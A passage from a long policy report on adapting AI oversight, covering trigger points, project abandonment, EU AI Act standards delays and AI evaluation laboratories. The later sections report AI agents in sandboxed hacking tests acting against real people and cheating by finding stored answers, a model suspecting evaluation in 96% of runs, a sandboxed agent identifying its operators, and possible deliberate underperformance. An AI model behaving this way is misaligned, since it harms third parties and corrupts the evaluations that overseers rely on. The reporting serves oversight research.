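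Modularity also introduces a new risk, because someone has to decide how the modules will connect before most of them exist, and that connection then becomes the hardest thing to change. A laboratory might design its system around sending short questions to a model from outside, then find that the important tests require an AI agent to work for weeks inside the developer's network. Replacing the questions would not solve that problem.

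### Staged money, adapters and expiry dates

With staged funding, an agency gets the money for each phase only after it has shown the results of the last one. This lets the funder change the plan later if each phase answers a question that matters for the next, such as whether developers will provide the access that a full laboratory would need. If the funder always makes the next payment whatever the results, staging only divides the funding into instalments.

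An adapter lets old and new designs work together. Britain's DCC built one to translate its network's messages into a form that early smart meters could process. An adapter can be much cheaper than replacement, but it cannot supply information that nobody collected. If incident reports from 2026 do not include the version of the AI model involved, no software in 2029 can add it. Adapters also make it easier to put off a conversion that would be better completed.

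A rule or programme with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. This helps when officials would otherwise let an outdated test run on for years. An expiry date on the oversight body itself is dangerous, because the body could disappear if the legislature was deadlocked when the date arrived. Expiry dates are safer on individual tests, reporting forms and technical rules, though an agency might renew these routinely without checking whether they still work.

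### Trigger points on the Thames

The planners of London's flood defences did not know how fast the sea would rise. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from North Sea surges. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, was based mainly on a rise of about 90 centimetres by the end of the century but also considered up to 2.7 metres. Building for 2.7 metres at once would have been very expensive and perhaps unnecessary. The planners instead worked out how much rise each possible defence could handle, from higher river walls to a new barrier, and when London would have to choose among them.

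The calculation depends on how long each defence takes to build. Suppose the existing barrier will be inadequate once the sea has risen another 60 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. Work must begin after a rise of 30 centimetres if the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, but after only 15 centimetres if it rises by 1.5 centimetres a year. The trigger point must therefore account for the speed of the rise as well as its height.

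The agency monitors sea level, the state of the defences and other indicators, and it reviews the plan periodically. The 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, partly so that the agency could close the barrier less often. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing the long-term solution. Because the planners had expected to revise their dates, they could change them without starting again.

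*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned this kind of planning into a general method and applied it to the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. Planners first list the possible actions and simulate many futures. For each action they estimate a "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting its target. They then draw a diagram like an underground railway map, with a line for each action and stations where they can change to another.

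In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners have four alternatives. Actions A and D would work for the rest of the century in every future considered. Action B would last only about five more years. Action C would work unless one particular scenario came true, in which case the planners would have to switch to another action. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route. Planners also choose what information to track (the signposts) and what values will trigger the next action.

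The dates need only be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of an action that will probably last 50 years, but might last 40 or 60. An AI agency will rarely have that much room for error. Suppose a test stops being informative once models score 90%, scores are rising by three points a month, and a harder test takes ten months to develop. Work on the replacement should start when models reach 60%, while the present test still seems to be working well. If scores then suddenly jump by 20 points, the replacement will not be ready in time, so the agency would be wise to always have the next test under development.

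Haasnoot and colleagues accept that following one plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works. The main argument for the method is that it makes planners ask early how long a replacement will take and what would make them start work on it.

### When nobody ends the project

A trigger point is useless if people ignore it. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that companies often fail to use the flexibility they have paid for. In the paper's view, a staged investment is valuable because the investor can abandon it, but many organisations are bad at doing so.

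A financial option has a market price that its holder cannot influence, and it expires on a fixed day. A research project usually has neither, and its managers can keep changing it. If a product fails with one group of customers, they can try another, and a method that does not work this year may work with more money. A success proves that a project can work, but no failure can rule that out, so managers always have an argument for continuing.

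People also see the decision to close a project differently depending on their position. A senior executive with twenty projects can close one to free money for the others, but the closure may damage the career of the manager who runs it. Adner and Levinthal describe this as the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one technology firm had a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

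The previous calculations show how much this matters. In Pindyck's example of a project that may need an expensive second phase, a firm that stops when the second phase proves necessary can expect to gain 0.4. A firm that always carries on can expect to lose 0.2. If a is the chance that it will stop when it should, the first phase is worth

`0.4 − 0.6 × (1 − a)`

which is positive only if a is more than one-third. An official who doubts that anyone would ever close the project should not approve the first phase.

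Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix a project's scope, deadlines and exit criteria before it begins. They admit that a team may then have to stop just after discovering something valuable that nobody was looking for.

Other management scholars, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, objected in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that abandonment is only one form of flexibility, since a firm can also shrink, expand or redirect a project. They added that people learn as they go, so criteria set at the start rest on the least knowledge. In one of their examples, a team planned a large investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After advice from McGrath, the team decided to begin with small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business, which was easier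 because it had spent less.

McGrath and colleagues also list practices that help organisations end projects, such as publicly announcing a spending limit, reviewing progress regularly, and having projects evaluated by people who did not start them. A study of the troubled baggage system at Denver's airport found that managers first recognised the problem, then re-examined what they were doing, looked for alternatives and finally carried out an exit.

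Two other replies were more optimistic about business than about government. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggested that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because ignoring options harms them. Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argued that organisations pour more money into failing projects mainly outside unregulated, profit-making business. A public agency has no competitor to punish it for keeping a useless test, so neither reply gives much reason to expect that it would drop one.

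In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answered that their critics had mistaken a real trade-off for a problem of implementation. They argued that an organisation that makes projects easy to end will lose some discoveries, however well it is managed. This seems right for public agencies. Several of the practices that McGrath and colleagues recommend, including spending limits and minimum targets, are commitments that somebody has to make in advance.

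An oversight body can reduce the loss by setting exit criteria for particular tools instead of for the whole organisation, since one bad test is no reason to stop testing AI. For example, a laboratory could commit to retiring a test if, after a year, its scores had not helped to predict how models behaved in use. The staff could then use the same computers, and anything they had learned, to work on another test.

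The rule for when a flexible design is worth its price also needs correcting. Let u be the chance that the agency will really use the cheap conversion when it needs to, instead of ending up with a full rebuild. Flexibility then pays when

`e < p × u × (R − c)`

In the earlier example, the flexible design cost an extra 20 and had an expected saving of 35, so it is worth buying only if u is above 20/35, or about 57%.

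### Programmes that planned to revise their rules

US Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to review existing regulations. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for evidence that agencies did so. Of the 32 initiatives they collected, mostly in environment, health and safety, only five had both a commitment to re-examine a policy and a way of producing new knowledge for the review.

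Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but did not change the rules. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

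Five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of the success rate. McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials, and they thought there might be more cases. Some unconfirmed reviews may also have happened without leaving a public record. Still, the researchers were looking for successes and found few.

Air quality is the fullest example. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the evidence, an outside committee checks their work, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. The EPA has missed the five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But the reviews did change policy. The standard for airborne particles first covered all suspended dust and smoke, then concentrated on particles smaller than 10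 micrometres, and later on those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly with illness.

Clean air rules accounted for about three-quarters of the estimated benefits of all American federal regulation, and one analyst attributed 90% of that share to controlling particles. On those figures, about two-thirds of the total benefit came from a standard that originally measured the wrong thing. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. McCray and colleagues think attracting such research is a major advantage of scheduled revision, because few people will fund research on a question that the government regards as closed.

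In aviation, accidents rather than fixed dates trigger safety reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport. The responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them. The board does not write the rules. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice.

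All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Outsiders usually imposed the reviews. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist them, since companies may be slow to comply with a rule that could soon disappear, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Some officials said they could not afford to re-examine old rules. A lack of money can also stop an established programme. A scientific panel used to update American nutrition guidelines about every five years, but after losing its core funding in 1995 it had to find sponsors for each review.

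### Eight doublings

Even an agency that obeys its trigger points may act too slowly. Utah expected to need at least 30 months to convert its roadside radios. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to about 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, over 30 months.

| Process | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
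|---|---|---|
| Utah's installation and checks | 4 | 1.1 |
| Utah's procurement and testing | 16 | 4.4 |
| The FCC's transition to C-V2X | 24 | 6.7 |
| Utah's whole conversion | 30 | 8.3 |
| The EPA's review cycle, if on time | 60 | 16.7 |

The trend may not last, but even if each doubling took twice as long, Utah's conversion would still span four doublings. Task length is also only a rough guide to how much an oversight system has to change. An incident database may not need to change when models become able to work for a week instead of a day, whereas a test of one-hour tasks would be obsolete.

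The comparison is most useful for deciding which procedures an agency can realistically repeat. An agency that needs procurement like Utah's for each new test will always be testing for the abilities of earlier models.

### Budgets, contracts and the power to decide

An agency needs money for changes before it knows what they will be. In the earlier example, a flexible design has an even chance of needing a conversion that costs £30 million. A budget based on the average would set aside £15 million, which would pay for only half the conversion if it were needed and would go unused if it were not. A finance ministry could pool the risk. If ten agencies each had such a system and their needs were independent, a shared fund of £210 million would cover seven conversions, which would be enough about 95% of the time. Ten separate reserves would tie up £300 million. But the needs of AI agencies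 are unlikely to be independent, because one change in how developers build models could make several systems obsolete in the same year, so the fund would have to be larger.

Contracts can settle many of the slow questions in advance. A supplier might agree to a price for replacing each module, to the agency's right to end the contract after each stage, and to giving the agency its data in a form that a competitor could use. If such a contract had saved Utah the ten months before its sample tests, its schedule would have fallen to 20 months, or between five and six doublings. Equipment changes would still be slow. Test questions and software need no delivery or roadside installation, so an agency with such a contract might be able to change them within weeks.

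A design can be changed later only if somebody has the authority to change it. A sensible division would let technical staff replace test questions and software, require the head of the agency to approve a new method, and leave the agency's purpose and legal powers to the legislature. A law can also make its start depend on a condition, as in the European Commission's proposal to make some AI duties start only once the supporting standards were ready. Such a law should also set a latest start date, in case the condition is never met.

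Staff with delegated authority to change a test quickly could also weaken it under pressure from a developer or a minister. As in the air quality programme, outside experts could check the evidence before the agency makes a major change. The agency could also publish its reasons and run the old and new tests on the same models for a few months. Running both would show whether the new test was easier to pass and let later analysts compare results from before and after the change.

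## Legal duties that depend on unfinished standards

When the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, it set dates for companies to meet certain duties, although no technical standard yet explained how to meet them. The standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties in July 2026, a week before the first of them would have begun. It had considered making the start depend on when the standards were ready, but chose fixed dates instead.

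### How the Act relies on standards

The duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some are stand-alone systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act requires both kinds to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify the level or how to measure it.

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the standards. A committee of experts agrees on a text, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal,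 the EU's legal gazette. Companies that follow the standard are then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but this is harder. With a standard for bias testing, the maker of a hiring tool could run the specified tests and keep the results. Without one, it has to invent its own tests and be ready to persuade a regulator that they are good enough. The standards newsletter adamleonsmith gives the example of radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, instead of doing their own, until the EU harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties in 2025.

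The Commission decides what to request and whether to approve the result, but it does not control the work in between. Seven of its officials attend the AI committee as observers. They can explain the law and warn that a draft is unlikely to pass, but they have no vote and cannot dictate the technical content.

### Why the standards were late

The committee, JTC 21, belongs jointly to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A timeline presented to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. In spring 2025 the Commission issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin. Even if JTC 21 had met that deadline, there would have been no time for the Commission to check the standards or for companies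 to adopt them before the duties began.

CEN and CENELEC attributed the delay to the standards' complexity and novelty. The adamleonsmith newsletter adds that the committee is unusually large, which slows consensus, and that the EU asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". In those areas, somebody has to find out which tests work before the committee can agree on a standard.

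The original timetable was also unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission wants to reduce this to four. Its 2023 request for AI standards allowed less than two years. JTC 21 missed the Act's timetable, but it produced its first standard for the Act in just over three years, much faster than average.

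In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the final formal vote. The law firm CMS reports that critics, including some of the standards' drafters, thought the shorter process and smaller drafting group would weaken consensus. JTC 21 also saves the consultation comments for the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after the first is published. A standard can therefore have full legal effect before it has stabilised, and a company that adopts the first version may soon have to adapt to another.

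According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October. It covers how a company should organise its quality management, which is probably easier to standardise than measuring accuracy or bias because it resembles what companies in other industries already do. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader set of standards still under development.

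Several of the other standards might not be ready until April 2027, according to CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. If the Commission then takes three months to approve them, as it did with EN 18286, companies will be able to rely on them from about July 2027.

### A conditional date or a fixed one

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of tools for complying with them. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Council and the responsible committees of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

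| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| In regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal would have let the Commission start the duties early. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the countdown would have started only once the Commission decided that "adequate measures" existed to help companies comply, even if standards had already been published. The Commission could have counted its own guidelines among these measures. Without a decision, the duties would have started on the final dates.

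Because the adopted law uses the same final dates, the option would have mattered only if the Commission had used it early enough. For stand-alone systems, it would have had to decide before 2 June 2027. If the remaining standards gain legal effect in July 2027, a Commission that waited for them would have missed that date and could have brought forward the duties for products by only a few weeks. The legislators therefore lost little by choosing fixed dates, unless the Commission would have been willing to start the duties based on guidelines alone.

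The proposal also relied on a signal which some of those involved had reasons to delay. Companies that sell high-risk systems save money until the duties take effect, and companies send experts to JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot see its members' interests or the minutes of its meetings. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the European Commission, but the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

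None of this shows that anyone slowed the work deliberately. Companies also have reasons to want standards soon, since standards make compliance cheaper, and a company that is already prepared would benefit if its competitors had to catch up. The Commission might have been tempted to wait too, because people would blame it if it declared the tools adequate and they turned out to be poor, and the duties would eventually start even if it made no decision.

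Under the adopted law, nobody can start the duties early, and slow standards do not postpone them automatically, but the legislators can change the dates a second time. A company that expects another postponement has a reason not to prepare, and if many companies are unprepared in 2027, their lobbyists can use that to argue for one. Governments might also welcome another postponement. The 2026 law attributes the first one partly to late standards and partly to member states' delay in setting up national authorities to enforce the Act. Those states' governments sit in the Council, which had to approve the new dates.

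### Was the postponement justified?

The Act sets out the duties, and companies can find their own ways to meet them before a standard exists. The usual argument for delay, that companies cannot comply with a specification that does not exist, is therefore not literally true. But companies might pay for tests in 2026 and have to replace them when the standard arrives. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

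The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. So it estimated how much companies would save, but not how much harm the duties would have prevented during the delay. The savings come to between 15 and 45 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The delay was a net loss if the duties would have prevented more harm than that.

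The duties might have achieved little in their first year, because nobody would have been checking whether companies complied in countries without a working authority. This is probably a better argument for delay than the missing standards, although it would have been better than delay if governments had appointed the authorities on time.

People lose protection while the duties are suspended. Someone rejected by a badly tested hiring tool in early 2027 can still rely on discrimination law, but the tool's maker did not have to meet the AI Act's requirements before selling it. Niestadt lists the European consumer organisation BEUC and Amnesty International's technology programme among the critics of the omnibus.

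The delay will reduce protection even after it ends, because the Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a stand-alone system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and AI companies change their products so often that many will lose the exemption.

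Another objection to postponement is that it removes the standards writers' deadline. The evidence is mixed. JTC 21 missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline, but CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure later that year, ten months before the duties were due to apply, and said they were responding to urgent demand. This suggests that the Act's start date put more pressure on them than the Commission's deadline did. More time might produce better standards, especially if the committee uses it to address comments it would otherwise have left for a second version.

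Some critics object to the duties themselves. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the omnibus only gave the EU more time. If that is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

### Flexible dates and legal certainty

A date that a regulator can move is harder for companies to plan around. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* says the Commission's proposal gave businesses "a moving target", because the Commission could start the duties sooner than expected. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. SMEunited, which represents small companies, instead wanted the dates to depend on the standards and official guidance, and two telecommunications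 associations asked for a full year after the standards were ready.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem for companies that get less notice. A company that needs ten months to comply can safely wait for the announcement if it gets a year's notice, but with six months' notice it has to start four months before an announcement it cannot predict. The Commission's proposal allowed only six months for stand-alone systems, so the objection has some force.

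With fixed dates, a company knows when its duties start, but not what the standards will require. If the last standards gain legal effect in July 2027, a company with ten months' work to do will have five months to do it. It would have had the same problem under the Commission's proposal, because the final date was the same. Guaranteeing it enough time would require a date that moves whenever the standards are late, but then the duties might never start.

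The fixed dates in the 2024 Act did not provide certainty either. For eight months after the Commission proposed the omnibus, companies did not know whether the duties for stand-alone systems would begin in August 2026. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised them to keep preparing, since the proposal might not pass. Companies that took this sensible advice paid for preparations earlier than their competitors, much like the American states that installed DSRC radios early.

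The EU could have avoided much of this by including a trigger point in the original Act. It could have listed the standards that had to be ready, promised a year's notice once they were, and set a final date. Companies could then have followed the progress of each standard and made their own forecasts. Instead, they had to guess what the Commission would consider "adequate measures".

### What can replace a missing standard

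Commission guidelines are easier to write and correct than other substitutes for technical standards. According to CADE Project, the Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards are not ready when the duties start. They would explain what the Commission expects, but would not bind anyone or give companies a presumption of compliance.

Guidelines can also be late. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which a company must determine before it needs any of the standards. The guidelines were still in draft in June 2026, less than two months before the original start date. Under the new law, the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until September 2027, only three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

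Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself if the standards bodies fail to produce adequate standards. They have more legal weight than guidelines. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance as with a harmonised standard, and a company that uses another method must show that its method is at least as good. They also give members of a standards committee less reason to stall, since the Commission can act without the committee.

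However, the Commission would have to answer the same technical questions as JTC 21. It has some expertise, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards, but criticising a draft is easier than inventing a reliable test for bias. Common specifications would help most where the experts agree on the content and only the procedure is unfinished, because the Commission could adopt much of their draft, and least where nobody yet knows how to measure what the specification would cover. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for using common specifications, and wider use of unfinished standards work to support compliance.

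The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, instead of waiting for harmonised standards. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Developers can rely on the code to show how they meet their duties, but following it does not give them a presumption of compliance.

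The code also has gaps. One commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* analysed what this means legally and provided a detailed checklist for doing it. Until then, developers had to work with an ambiguous text, but they at least had duties, and the Commission could see which parts needed explaining.

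A similar code would probably work less well for high-risk systems. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and few companies make the most advanced ones, so the Commission can settle many questions by talking to those companies. High-risk systems come from far more companies, and national authorities will do most of the supervision. If a code for these systems were equally vague, the same hiring tool could pass in one country and fail in another.

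## Evaluation facilities

While the EU waits for agreed ways to measure AI systems, several laboratories already test them with their own methods, which they revise as the models improve. If an agency sets up such a laboratory, the computers and software can stay useful for years, but a set of test questions may lose most of its value within a year.

### From access to report

In 2025, METR, which measures AI abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes this as a big step forward in judging whether new models risk a catastrophic loss of control. A public laboratory would follow a similar process.

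An evaluation laboratory first needs access to the model, along with information that only the developer has. An outsider can't easily find out, for example, whether the developer trained the model on questions like those in the test. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. An access agreement can last for years and cover successive models, but a voluntary agreement lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Replacing an agreement costs little money, though the laboratory may have nothing to test during the negotiations.

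Evaluators run the model in a sandbox, a group of computers set up so that the model's actions cannot cause damage outside. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that this is hard. For a test of hacking ability, it gave AI agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI reported the incident in August and could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. The work took several teams, but AISI did not have to start again with new computers.

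Test software gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools, and scores the result. AISI released its software, Inspect, free of charge in April 2024 and was still building on it in June 2026. A new laboratory can use Inspect, so most of its work will be learning the software and adapting its own tests. Staff also need to read the records of what the model did, because a score alone can mislead. For example, a model that finds a stored answer instead of breaking into the target system gets credit for an ability it has not shown. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and METR also found many cases through an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning.

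Experts supply the tasks, and evaluators often pay skilled people to attempt them so that the model can be compared with a human. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, that price shocked many academics in 2024, but harder tests now cost far more.

Finally, the laboratory writes its report, which the developer usually checks for confidential information. The conclusions go out of date when the developer releases a better model, but the records behind them remain useful, like those of the nuclear-test network.

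An evaluation laboratory with too few specialists falls behind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay METR's measurements for some time after a model's release, or force METR to skip a model entirely. Staff also leave, and if a fifth of them go each year, only about half the original team will remain after three years.

The following lifespans and costs are rough estimates from these examples and ordinary experience with computers.

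| Part | How long it stays useful | What replacing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Several years, if the developer cooperates | Little money, but perhaps months without testing |
| Specialist staff | About three years before half have left | Recruitment and months of training |
| Computers | Four or five years | A lot, but they have other uses |
| Safeguards around the computers | One or two years | Up to two months of interrupted testing |
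| Test software | Three years or more, with maintenance | Little, because free software exists |
| Tasks and human comparisons | Six to 18 months | From $100,000 to several million dollars |
| Report | Until the next important model | Another evaluation |

### How fast tests age

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of expert knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Unlike the earlier model, Fable could use tools, which may account for some of the improvement. Taken at face value, the two results amount to an average rise in the top score of three percentage points a month.

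METR tries to avoid the problem of a fixed maximum score by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives them tasks that skilled people have also done and rates each task by how long those people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks, its time horizon is eight hours. A user who needed the same model to succeed 80% of the time could give it only tasks of up to two hours, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean anyone can rely on the model for a full day's work.

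Any given set of tasks can measure time horizons only up to a limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR first published these measurements in March 2025, so its test lost much of its precision within a year. Cotra works at METR, so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of its tests.

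METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from this update and is based mainly on software tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and are improving on work that is harder to score.

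AI models are still weak at some evaluation work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can improve models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but this is harder when nobody can quickly check an answer. A laboratory therefore cannot yet leave the design of new tests to the models it is testing.

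The human comparisons are becoming particularly expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At $1 million, that is about $310 an hour. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of the best models will rise from 27 to 32 hours in about a month, to about 270 hours in a year and to about 2,700 in two years. At the same hourly rate, comparisons for 50 tasks would cost about $8.5 million if each task took 270 hours and $86 million if each took 2,700.

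Money would not solve the problem anyway, because a person working full time would need 16 months to finish one 2,700-hour task, and by then the models' horizon would have doubled another four times. Evaluators will have to estimate how long the longest tasks take, as METR already does for some of them, or judge the models in other ways.

### How far to trust the time horizons

METR publishes its code and raw data, so outsiders have been able to check its earlier results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although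 both are tenfold increases. This affects comparisons with old models more than the recent trend, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler examined uncertainty in METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

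A time horizon is also a poor measure of what AI does in an ordinary workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. For tasks on which the models succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, and company work is messier than a test with a clear answer. Even so, an agency that wants to know how much work AI can take over should also collect data from real use.

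### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports another reason why tests lose value. AISI's alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In 96% of cases in this evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

The figure does not show that Mythos behaved better because of this. A restaurant kitchen that recognises the food inspector may be clean every day or only on that day, and the inspection alone cannot show which. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

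Evaluators could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but if it does so in 96% of runs, they would need about 2,500 runs to keep 100. Those 100 might also be unusual, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help, though they are hard to make. AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Although AISI had taken precautions against such discoveries, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

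Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model would have to fail on purpose to distort the result. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be failing on purpose, based partly on another AI's review of its reasoning. But AISI now warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. An agency should therefore expect to replace its methods for checking results as well as its test questions.

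### The British institute

The British government established AISI in November 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its annual budget is about $80 million, judging from a comparison by the Associated Press. AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

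The institute has built its evaluation tools gradually, following the modular approach. It published the Inspect software five months after its founding and added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024. It released a toolkit for sandboxes in August 2025 and a method for analysing transcripts in February 2026. Because Inspect is free, it could become a de facto standard, which would spread any mistakes in its design.

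Evaluators usually limit how much compute an agent may use on a task, partly to save money. AISI found that raising this limit changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the best models seem to improve. A laboratory with a small computing budget could therefore wrongly report that a model is safe because it ended the test too soon. AISI has since released free software that uses more compute where results are uncertain and stops once they are precise.

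### The American testing bodies

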